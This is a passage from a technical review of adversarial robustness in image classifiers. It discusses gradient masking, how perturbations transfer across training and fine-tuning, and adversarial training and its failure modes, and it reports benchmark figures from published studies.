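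Long training on cross-entropy can produce the second kind of saturation without any penalty. Conditions in the photograph experiments of Humayun and colleagues favoured this. They used no weight decay, so nothing pulled the weights back towards zero. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so the weights keep moving at a good pace even when the gradient is small. This can lead to an apparent gain in robustness that disappears under a strong set of attacks, as happened with the ResNet-18 that Gomes trained for 100 epochs.

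The effect of batch normalisation is consistent with two explanations. Batch normalisation could prevent delayed robustness by keeping region borders near the images, as Humayun and colleagues think. But it also controls the scale of each layer's output, which might slow the growth of the scores and keep the gradients usable. In that case PGD would continue to work on the normalised network.

Humayun and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, AutoAttack. A figure in their appendix shows accuracy under this attack rising late in training too, which they take as a sign that delayed robustness is universal. This is better evidence than a rise under PGD, because saturated gradients are less likely to defeat all four of AutoAttack's component attacks. However, the accompanying text does not state the perturbation budget or the accuracy reached, and a network whose accuracy rose by only a few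 percentage points could still be largely vulnerable.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a network's robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The combined network kept its clean accuracy and lost only a few percent under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. It also resisted the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, but an attack designed to get around gradient masking succeeded almost every time. The network had no random parts or missing derivatives, and Boytsov and colleagues found no numerical anomalies. Square Attack was partly effective, so its result is worth checking separately when a network may be masking its gradients.

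*Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (Tan and Huang, 2023) provides some independent evidence that networks become smoother after fitting their data. Tan and Huang trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and measured how much its outputs changed when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to the training images. The change became smaller after training accuracy had reached 100%. Saturation is an unlikely cause, because the network was trained with squared error to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, which does not reward ever-larger scores. However, they measured sensitivity to random noise, not to adversarial perturbations.

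### A stronger attack with a much smaller budget

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with AutoAttack to rule out gradient masking. The experiments covered a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and two vision transformers, ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10 and the larger ViT Small on Imagenette. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine information across them. In every case, robust accuracy rose late in training while local complexity fell. This happened in the transformers even though they use layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a single image instead of across a batch.

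The attack was stronger than in the earlier study, but the budgets for photographs were far smaller.

| | Humayun and colleagues | Fahradyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
| Steps of the gradient attacks | 10, or 100 on MNIST | 10, with 5 restarts |
| Attack without gradients | none in the main experiments | Square Attack, 2,000 tries |
| Budget on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.0025 |
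| Budget on MNIST | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.03 |

A budget of 0.0025 is less than two-thirds of one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is more than twelve times larger, and the standard MNIST budget of 0.3 is ten times the one Fahradyan and colleagues used. Their version of AutoAttack was also weaker than the standard one, which takes 100 gradient steps and allows Square Attack 5,000 tries. The study is therefore evidence of a real increase in robustness, but only against extremely small perturbations.

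Even at that budget, much of the vulnerability remained. The smaller transformer classified 71.88% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 39.84% of its answers stayed the same under attack. Its robust accuracy was at most 39.84%, because that measure counts only images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. The attack therefore succeeded on at least 44% of the images the network had originally classified correctly. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 images, which would make them uncertain by about eight points either way, too little to change the conclusion.

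The same experiment tested a possible cause. *Massive activations* are a handful of values inside a network that grow thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in language models, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in networks trained on images. They argue that these values move an image's internal representation away from the points where units switch on or off. The distance between a representation x and the border of a unit with weights w and bias b is

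|w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

If one entry of x is very large and the unit gives it enough weight, that entry dominates the sum, so the distance is large almost regardless of the other entries. A small change to the image then switches few units on or off.

Setting the four largest activations in the transformer to zero raised local complexity from 47.55 to 61.97 and lowered the share of answers that survived the attack from 39.84% to 21.88%. Setting four randomly chosen activations to zero left the figures almost unchanged, at 47.20 and 38.75%. These massive activations thus matter for the network's stability. But removing them also cut clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so some of the lost stability may come from general damage to the network. A damaged network gives answers with lower confidence, which makes them easier to change.

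Massive activations might also make gradients less reliable, since very large internal values can accompany very large scores. Fahradyan and colleagues guard against this better than Humayun and colleagues did. The image results from Fahradyan and colleagues would be stronger if they reported Square Attack on its own, at several budgets, for weights saved early and late in training.

### Fragile features can come later

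Extra training can also lower robustness. In 2021, Philipp Benz and colleagues reported that image classifiers mainly learn robust features first and non-robust features later. In the later phase, accuracy on clean images can keep improving while the network becomes easier to attack, so stopping early would give a less accurate but more robust network. Nakkiran's network, which lost its robustness while fitting wrong labels, is an extreme case in which the later phase adds nothing useful.

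Benz and colleagues also found that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features, which offers another explanation of why it removes delayed robustness. On this account, those features make the network fragile, and the position of its region borders may be a side effect. One could test which explanation is right by training networks with and without batch normalisation on images that contain mainly robust features, such as those made by Ilyas and colleagues. The difference in robustness should become much smaller if the features are the cause, but persist if the borders are.

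Robust accuracy in a single network might be relatively high after a few epochs, drop as the network learns fragile features, and recover slightly after the network has fitted every image. Measurements at only two points in training could then show either a rise or a fall, depending on their timing.

For now, whether longer training makes a classifier robust depends on the architecture, the size of the perturbation and the attack used to test it. With batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks use, even the researchers who discovered delayed robustness found little or no improvement on CIFAR-10. Without it, longer training does seem to protect some images against changes of less than one brightness step, and on MNIST against changes of 0.03. The evidence for robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from ten steps of PGD, applied to networks whose training encourages saturated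 gradients. Running the full AutoAttack at 8/255 on the ResNet-18, after 10,000 and again after 200,000 training steps, would show how much of the measured rise in robustness is real.

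## More data, larger models and fine-tuning

Developers seldom keep training a finished classifier on the same images for hundreds of thousands of steps. More often they collect more images, build a larger network, or *fine-tune* an existing one by training it further on a new dataset or task. All of these change the weights, so it is again unclear whether stored adversarial images still mislead the network and whether it is still vulnerable to any. If a stored image does still mislead the network, the network is still vulnerable, because that image is an adversarial example for the new weights.

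### Old perturbations on later checkpoints and retrained networks

A network's weights change little from one epoch to the next, so altered images should keep most of their effect over short stretches of training. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) confirms this for an adversarially trained network, where both measures of transfer between neighbouring epochs were above 0.93. One measure compares the loss that the same altered images cause on the two sets of weights, and a value of 1 would mean that the images kept their full effect.

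In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained two ResNet-18 networks separately on CIFAR-10, using ordinary training. They made adversarial examples from the first network at every third epoch and tested them on the second network at every third epoch. Examples made between about epochs 20 and 40 misled the second network at almost every stage of its training, and did so more effectively than examples made later.

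In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) found the same pattern with a ResNet-50 and ten target networks of various designs. In the table, the results at a budget of 0.05 are from Miller and Vosoughi, and those at 4/255, a budget less than a third as large, are from Gubri and colleagues. All the targets were fully trained.

| Images made on | Tested on | Budget | Success, source stopped early | Success, source fully trained |
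|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | another ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 97.8% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 0.05 | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ten networks | 4/255 | 70.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ten networks | 4/255 | 20.0% | 17.8% |

On CIFAR-10, most altered images still work on a network trained from scratch with different starting weights, but on ImageNet, at the smaller budget, about four-fifths fail.

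The advantage of stopping early is usually explained by Benz and colleagues' proposal that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. Gubri and colleagues tested this with two altered datasets built by Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, perturbations made with a network trained on the non-robust images should transfer better the longer it trains. Instead, transfer from both networks peaked at about epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. This is evidence against the proposal as an explanation of transfer, but transfer only indirectly indicates which features a network uses, so the result doesn't refute the claim that networks become easier to attack late in training.

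The peaks came just after the learning rate dropped. When Gubri and colleagues moved the drop to a different epoch, the peak moved with it, and there was no peak when the learning rate stayed constant. The loss was also less sensitive to small changes in the weights at the peaks. They therefore tried a training method that keeps the loss low in a wide neighbourhood around the current weights. Perturbations from the resulting networks succeeded 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet. So a perturbation seems more likely to keep working when the weights change if small changes to the original weights barely raise the loss.

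Chance also affects how often perturbations made for one network fool another. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports tests on 100 target networks with perturbations from two source networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two sets of perturbations had noticeably different success rates.

Some of the agreement between networks may arise before they have learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with different starting weights and different batches of images. For each test image, he measured the angle between the directions of change that most easily caused each network to misclassify it. Before training, the angle was close to 90°, as expected of random directions in 3,072 dimensions. After a single training step,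 it was below 40° in one pair, although both networks were still no more accurate than chance. BenShmuel suggests that the first step changes both networks' first-layer weights in similar ways and, if it is large enough, outweighs the random starting weights.

If so, useful features are not the only reason why perturbations transfer. But BenShmuel measured angles, not errors, and he reported every angle above 90° as 180° minus that angle. Some of the directions that appear to agree could therefore be opposite, and a perturbation that hurts one network would then help the other.

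### Old perturbations after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so old perturbations should be more likely to keep working after fine-tuning than after retraining. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with *universal* perturbations, each a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. They computed each pattern from a publicly available pre-trained network and ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 0.05. Then they fine-tuned the network on ten other tasks, including recognizing car models, pets and textures, and added the unchanged pattern to the test images.

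An existing type of universal perturbation, aimed at the network's final outputs, lost much of its effect after fine-tuning. With a ResNet-101, its success rate fell from 88.14% on ImageNet to an average of 43.86% on the ten tasks. Ban and Dong's patterns instead disturb the first layers, which detect the edges and simple textures that all photographs share and which fine-tuning changes least. These patterns produced average error rates of 72.20% on the ResNet-101, 77.80% on a ResNet-50 and 95.30% on a vision transformer.

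The rates include mistakes the network would have made without the perturbation, but this makes little difference to the conclusion for the transformer. The least effective pattern Ban and Dong tried on it produced an average error rate of 22.64%, so ordinary mistakes probably account for less than a quarter of the 95.30%.

More fine-tuning didn't always make the perturbation less effective. One network fine-tuned on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, reached 95.38% accuracy on clean images after five epochs and classified 55.02% of the perturbed images correctly. By epoch 19, its clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but its accuracy on perturbed images had fallen to 28.96%. The perturbation was the same throughout, so further training on clean images had made the network more vulnerable to it.

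How well a universal pattern still works after fine-tuning depends on how the original network was trained. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares three transformers of the same size, with perturbations limited to 10/255. It also tests a perturbation computed separately for each test image, using only the pre-trained weights. This perturbation targets the layers of the pre-trained network that are easiest to disturb. The table gives average error rates on ten tasks after fine-tuning all the weights.

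| Original training | Ban and Dong's universal pattern | Separate perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing patches (MAE) | 94.74% | 94.77% |
| Classifying labelled pictures (AugReg) | 34.39% | 96.44% |
| Matching altered versions of a picture (DINO) | 23.02% | 88.13% |

The universal pattern works on one of the three models, but all three keep weaknesses after fine-tuning that an attacker can find with only the original weights. The first layers were easiest to disturb in the MAE model, the middle layers in the DINO model, and the last layers in the AugReg model. Testing with only the universal pattern would have suggested that fine-tuning the DINO model had solved most of the problem.

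Many developers now fine-tune only a small part of a model. LoRA, for example, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose effect is added to them. Per-image perturbations caused slightly more errors in such models, with an average error rate of 95.22% across the three types of pre-training, compared with 93.11% in models where all the weights were fine-tuned. The difference was larger for the universal pattern, which had average error rates of 63.22% and 50.72%.

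The new task can be quite different from the old one. Zheng and colleagues attacked a system built on the MAE transformer that outlines objects in a scene. The average overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones fell from 48.13 to 15.54. The main accuracy score of a system that locates objects fell from 51.5 to 35.6. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) also reports that perturbations made for a pre-trained network kept working after full fine-tuning on four datasets, and after pruning removed between 10% and 70% of the weights.

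### When the old perturbation fails and a new one succeeds

A linear classifier shows how an old perturbation can fail without any gain in robustness. Suppose it has 3,072 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and gives an image a score of 0.60, where any positive score is correct. As calculated earlier for weights of this size, the best attack at a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96, which lowers it to −0.36.

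Now suppose that further training reverses the signs of a quarter of the weights, and that the unaltered image still scores 0.60. If the attacker reuses the old perturbation, 2,304 of its changes still lower the score, but the other 768 now raise it. The score falls by (2,304 − 768) × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.48, which isn't enough to change the classification. But the attacker can compute a new perturbation in which all 3,072 changes lower the score.

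| Image | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| With the old perturbation | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| With a perturbation made for these weights | −0.36 | −0.36 |

Training changes where the errors are, but the smallest perturbation that misleads the classifier is still about 5/255.

Zheng and colleagues got a similar result, although their training was designed to remove one kind of perturbation. They fine-tuned the AugReg transformer on CIFAR-10 images carrying Ban and Dong's universal perturbations. It then correctly classified 97.89% of test images with such a perturbation, about the same as for unaltered images (97.69%). Without this training, the figure was about 80%. But when they computed a separate perturbation for each image, accuracy was only 26.25%. They computed those perturbations from the pre-trained weights, so a search aimed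 at the fine-tuned weights might have found even more errors, and 26.25% is therefore an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy at 10/255.

The DINO transformer gave nearly the same result, with 98.36% and 24.35%. The MAE transformer, however, classified 96.25% of the separately altered images correctly after training on universal perturbations, probably because both attacks disturb the same early layers in that model. Only a search for new perturbations against its retrained weights could show whether it had become robust or now misclassified images altered in other ways.

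*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that universal perturbations changed a network's answer on 93.7% of images. After five more epochs of training on images with these perturbations, newly computed ones still changed 76.2% of answers. Repeating this training gave 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring the figure below 76.2%.

### Does scale remove the vulnerability?

Theory leaves open whether more data alone can make a classifier robust. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) tested the effect of a large amount of additional ordinary data by comparing networks trained only on a target dataset with networks first trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the same target. On most datasets, the pre-trained networks were more accurate on unaltered images but less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, where training from scratch already works well, pre-training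 hardly improved accuracy on unaltered images but made the network much less robust.

Fine-tuning all the weights made the networks more robust than fine-tuning only some of them, which suggests that part of the fragility is inherited from the ImageNet weights. But the partly fine-tuned networks were also less accurate on clean images, and a network that fits its task poorly is easier to mislead for that reason alone.

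Old perturbations also provide evidence about larger models, because a model's robust accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy under a transferred attack. Zheng and colleagues attacked vision transformers of three sizes, pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images and fully fine-tuned. The numbers of weights are approximate, and the last two columns are calculated from the error rates on CIFAR-10 and on Food-101, a set of food photographs.

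| Model | Weights | Average error on four tasks | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at most | Robust accuracy on Food-101, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 93.07% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 88.25% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-Large | 300 million | 75.25% | 28.5% | 3.7% |

On average, the perturbations worked less well on larger models, but this doesn't show that larger models are more robust. An attack that uses only the pre-trained weights may transfer less well to the fine-tuned weights of a larger network. The ranking of the models also depends on the attack. An older per-image method caused the highest average error on ViT-Base (91.15%), compared with 74.41% on ViT-Small. Small differences mean little here, because the error rate for a ViT-Base with the same type of pre-training on CIFAR-10 is 86.10% in this comparison but 91.94% elsewhere in the paper. The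 bounds for Food-101 are the most informative, since even the largest model had almost no robust accuracy. The perturbation budget was 10/255, slightly more than the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and two and a half times the usual budget on ImageNet.

CLIP learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. It measures how well a picture matches a caption by a similarity score of at most 1. According to Salvatore and colleagues, a photograph that fits a vague caption such as "an image of a cat" typically scores about 0.3, while random noise scores about 0.25. By starting from noise and following the gradient, they raised the score above 0.6. This shows that CLIP's scores can be highest on pictures that look like nothing, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy, because the search had no perturbation budget. Stanislav Fort, who co-wrote the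 paper, had already shown in 2021 that CLIP has adversarial examples. Many multimodal language models receive pictures through an encoder of this type, so they may well inherit the weakness, as the systems that locate and outline objects did.

Larger models do improve in other ways that are also called robustness. They often handle blur, noise and unfamiliar styles, such as sketches, better than smaller models do, and they rely more on shape. In 2023, researchers at Google tested ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, on pictures in which shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The model classified them by shape 87% of the time, much closer to the human figure of 96% than earlier models had come. But nobody had searched for those pictures to mislead that particular model. A model that prefers shape on them could still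 misclassify images very close to nearly every photograph.

A network could make a tenth as many errors in noise as before and still have a robust accuracy close to zero. By the formula that Ford and colleagues used, cutting the error rate in noise from 10% to 1% less than doubles the distance to the nearest error. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that distance rises from 0.13 to 0.23, while an attack budget of 8/255 allows a change of length 1.74 to a small image.

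### Fine-tuning a robust model on clean images

Ordinary training can make a robust network vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues' sphere classifier started with a perfect decision boundary but had adversarial examples after 1,000 steps of training. Fine-tuning a robust photograph classifier on clean images carries the same risk.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Perturbations made with the original weights then caused error rates well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA, compared with averages above 90% for ordinarily pre-trained models. Some of the benefit of adversarial training therefore seems to carry over to the new tasks, at least against perturbations made with the original weights.

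With LoRA the error rate was almost ten points higher than with full fine-tuning, although clean accuracy was similar. Zheng and colleagues call this a previously unknown weakness of LoRA. But searching for new perturbations against each fine-tuned model might reverse the order. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so old perturbations should work better on the new model, but it might also keep more of the original robustness for the same reason. Full fine-tuning could make old perturbations fail while allowing smaller new ones to cause errors, as a change of signs did in the linear classifier.

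Separating these effects would require running the same strong attack on the model's current weights before and after clean fine-tuning, with each method. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) notes that there is still no comprehensive comparison of fine-tuned models across attacks and datasets.

Even where robustness survives fine-tuning, it may cover only the kind of change that the original training included. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* reports attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier built on an adversarially pre-trained network. Small perturbations became slightly less effective, but stronger ones succeeded. A visible patch covering part of the picture worked as well as before.

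## Training on adversarial examples themselves

Fine-tuning on clean images can preserve or erode robustness, but a model must first acquire it. The most dependable way to make a model robust so far is adversarial training, which computes the loss on adversarial examples generated during training. This substantially reduces vulnerability, including to attacks not used in training. But adversarial training can fail in its own ways, and even the best resulting models can still be fooled on many images.

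### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues replace the ordinary training loss with the worst one an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximisation is an attack on an image x with label y, and the outer minimisation is training. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

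1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for seven steps of 2/255.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss for the weights using the original labels, and update the weights.
4. Discard the altered images. When the same photographs come up again, attack them afresh.

The fourth step is essential because different inputs fool the model once its weights change. With a seven-step attack, however, each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

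Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. The gradient at the attacked image then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly, since ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

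### The gradient that ordinary training lacks

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. If q is the score in favour of the correct label, an L∞ attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, so the logistic loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−(q − ε‖w‖₁))).

The earlier classifier, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, gave an image a score of 0.60. If training made every weight 20 times larger, the score would rise to 12, but an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 would lower it by 19.3.

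| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Score used in the loss | 12 | −7.3 |
| Loss | 0.000006 | 7.3 |
| Size of the slope | 0.000006 | 0.999 |

Although the attack on this image succeeds, ordinary training has almost no error left to correct on it. Adversarial training instead computes the logistic loss on the attacked version of the image, where the slope of the loss is close to its maximum.

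The update to weight i depends on this slope multiplied by y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ). A weight therefore grows only if its input supports the correct answer by more than ε on average, where images with a high loss count for more. If the support is weaker, training shrinks the weight, because an attacker could reverse the input's contribution. Adversarial training penalises non-robust features in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula in 2014 and noted that, unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights, this penalty fades once the classifier is confident even under attack.

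Mądry and colleagues used their method to train an MNIST network that classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps, 20 restarts and a budget of 0.3. A network of the same design with ordinary training scored 6.4% under the one-step attack. Small networks sometimes learned nothing from PGD training and gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training had taught them to tell the digits apart. A robust boundary must lie some distance from every training image, so it is more complicated and takes a larger network to represent.

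On CIFAR-10, adversarial training protected a network far better against existing adversarial images than against new ones made for it. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 86.0% of PGD images made for an ordinarily trained copy of it. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% on adversarial images made using its own weights.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks is the obvious way to save time. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that it can work almost as well as PGD training or fail completely, depending on small details of the attack. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested them using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

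| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

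The failures are examples of *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while becoming more robust to the one-step attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a ResNet-18 run in which this happened at around epoch 13. Accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped sharply, and accuracy under the one-step attack jumped on both training and test images.

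*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking. A single step of size ε from the original image moves every colour value to the edge of its allowed range. The network can lower its training loss by changing the loss gradient at the original image so that this step produces an image it classifies correctly. It still misclassifies many other images within the allowed range, but training never includes them. A random start spreads the training images over more of that range. A step of 16/255, twice the budget, moves every value to an edge regardless of where it started, which is consistent with the return of the collapse in the table.

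Random starts do not always prevent collapse. On a longer schedule, training with the recommended step size of 10/255 still collapsed. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several further remedies, including one that keeps the gradients at clean and attacked images similar, but describes the mechanism behind the collapse as still poorly explained. The problem is still a standard test for faster methods, and *SORA* (2026) includes one-step training as a baseline because it is known to collapse. Developers can detect the collapse with little computation by running PGD on a batch of training images from time to time.

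### Robust overfitting

Even with a strong attack, training for longer can make a classifier less robust on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust test error, the share of test images misclassified under attack, fell to a minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried.

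| Dataset and L∞ budget | Robust test error, best | Robust test error, end | Clean test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy improved slightly while robustness fell, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training. The ImageNet result comes from continuing to train a published robust model, and its final error fluctuated by about nine points.

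A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training images. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but not on new ones, which is the reverse of delayed robustness. This fits the evidence from Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs more training examples than clean accuracy does.

The best remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and kept the weights that did best on those images under attack. With a ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the lowest error at any point in training (46.7%). Training to the end with a penalty on large weights gave 55.2%. They also tried two kinds of data augmentation. Hiding a patch of each image gave 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%.

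Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in algorithms. TRADES, a popular variant, penalizes the model for giving different answers to an image and its attacked copy. Its published robust error of 43.4% had seemed clearly better than that of PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained a model with TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%, whereas plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% in a like-for-like comparison.

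### More images, real and synthetic

Larger networks had lower robust error but still overfitted. Of the remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. When they added 500,000 small photographs from the web, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and stopped early, robust error on the ResNet-18 fell to 40.2%.

Later work replaced web photographs with synthetic images. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can produce as many CIFAR-10-like images as a developer wants. By 2023, networks trained on up to 50 million such images had reached about 71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

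Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on between 5 and 100 million images from generators of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images statistically indistinguishable from real ones, their main formula is

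L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become, and worse synthetic images raise it.

The fit suggested that earlier record holders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights, using the same computing budget as an earlier network with 267 million. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the larger network. Their largest run used 300 million distinct synthetic images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network reached 71.7% robust accuracy without training directly on any real photographs. However, the models that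 generated the synthetic images had been trained on CIFAR-10, so synthetic data seems to help by letting networks use more of the information in the original photographs.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best model needed a little over 10²¹. Extrapolating this far is risky, and the fit covers only one family of networks, one training method and one perturbation budget. A better algorithm could change every constant in the formula. The prediction is therefore stronger evidence that current methods will not reach 90% by scaling alone than that robustness in general has this limit.

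### Attacks that change the picture for people too

Part of the predicted limit may come from the benchmark. When AutoAttack altered the 10,000 test images, the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these 2,629 altered images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, because the perturbation had made the object hard to recognise or look like something else. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

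If people would correctly label every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the scaling formula. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%. A budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to change the correct answer for some CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier is not at fault for failing on those.

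The study was small, and all three human raters were on the research team. The agreement between the two figures near 90% could also be a coincidence. The perturbations were designed to fool one network rather than people, and a more robust network would fail on different images. Even so, invalid images explain only about a quarter of the network's failures, and it misclassified 1,902 images that people could label.

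### The best results in 2026, and their price

The RobustBench leaderboard gives the best verified figures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared its leading entries, compiled in July 2026, with the best classifiers trained without attacks. The newest model on the leaderboard at that time was from 2024.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, clean accuracy |
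|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a method that Sajjad Amini and colleagues published in 2024. It modifies an adversarially trained network so that internal features that deviate only slightly from their average are replaced by that average. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues by about 1.5 percentage points. Removing small deviations also blocks their gradients, so some of that gain could be gradient masking.

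Adversarial training considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on these images as the best ordinary classifier, though this comparison overstates the effect of adversarial training because the best ordinary classifiers use different designs and sometimes more data. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. The average loss in accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, for the 41 models with an exact match, and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

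The gap in clean accuracy is smaller for recent models. Ordinary wide residual networks, the type that leads on CIFAR-10, reach about 96%, two or three points above the robust network. But the robust network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and the ordinary ones did not. So the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues derived for their artificial task also appears in practice, although we can't tell from these figures whether it is unavoidable for photographs.

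### Perturbations that training did not include

Adversarial training optimizes robustness only within the chosen perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was as high or higher at smaller budgets, but dropped sharply just above 0.3.

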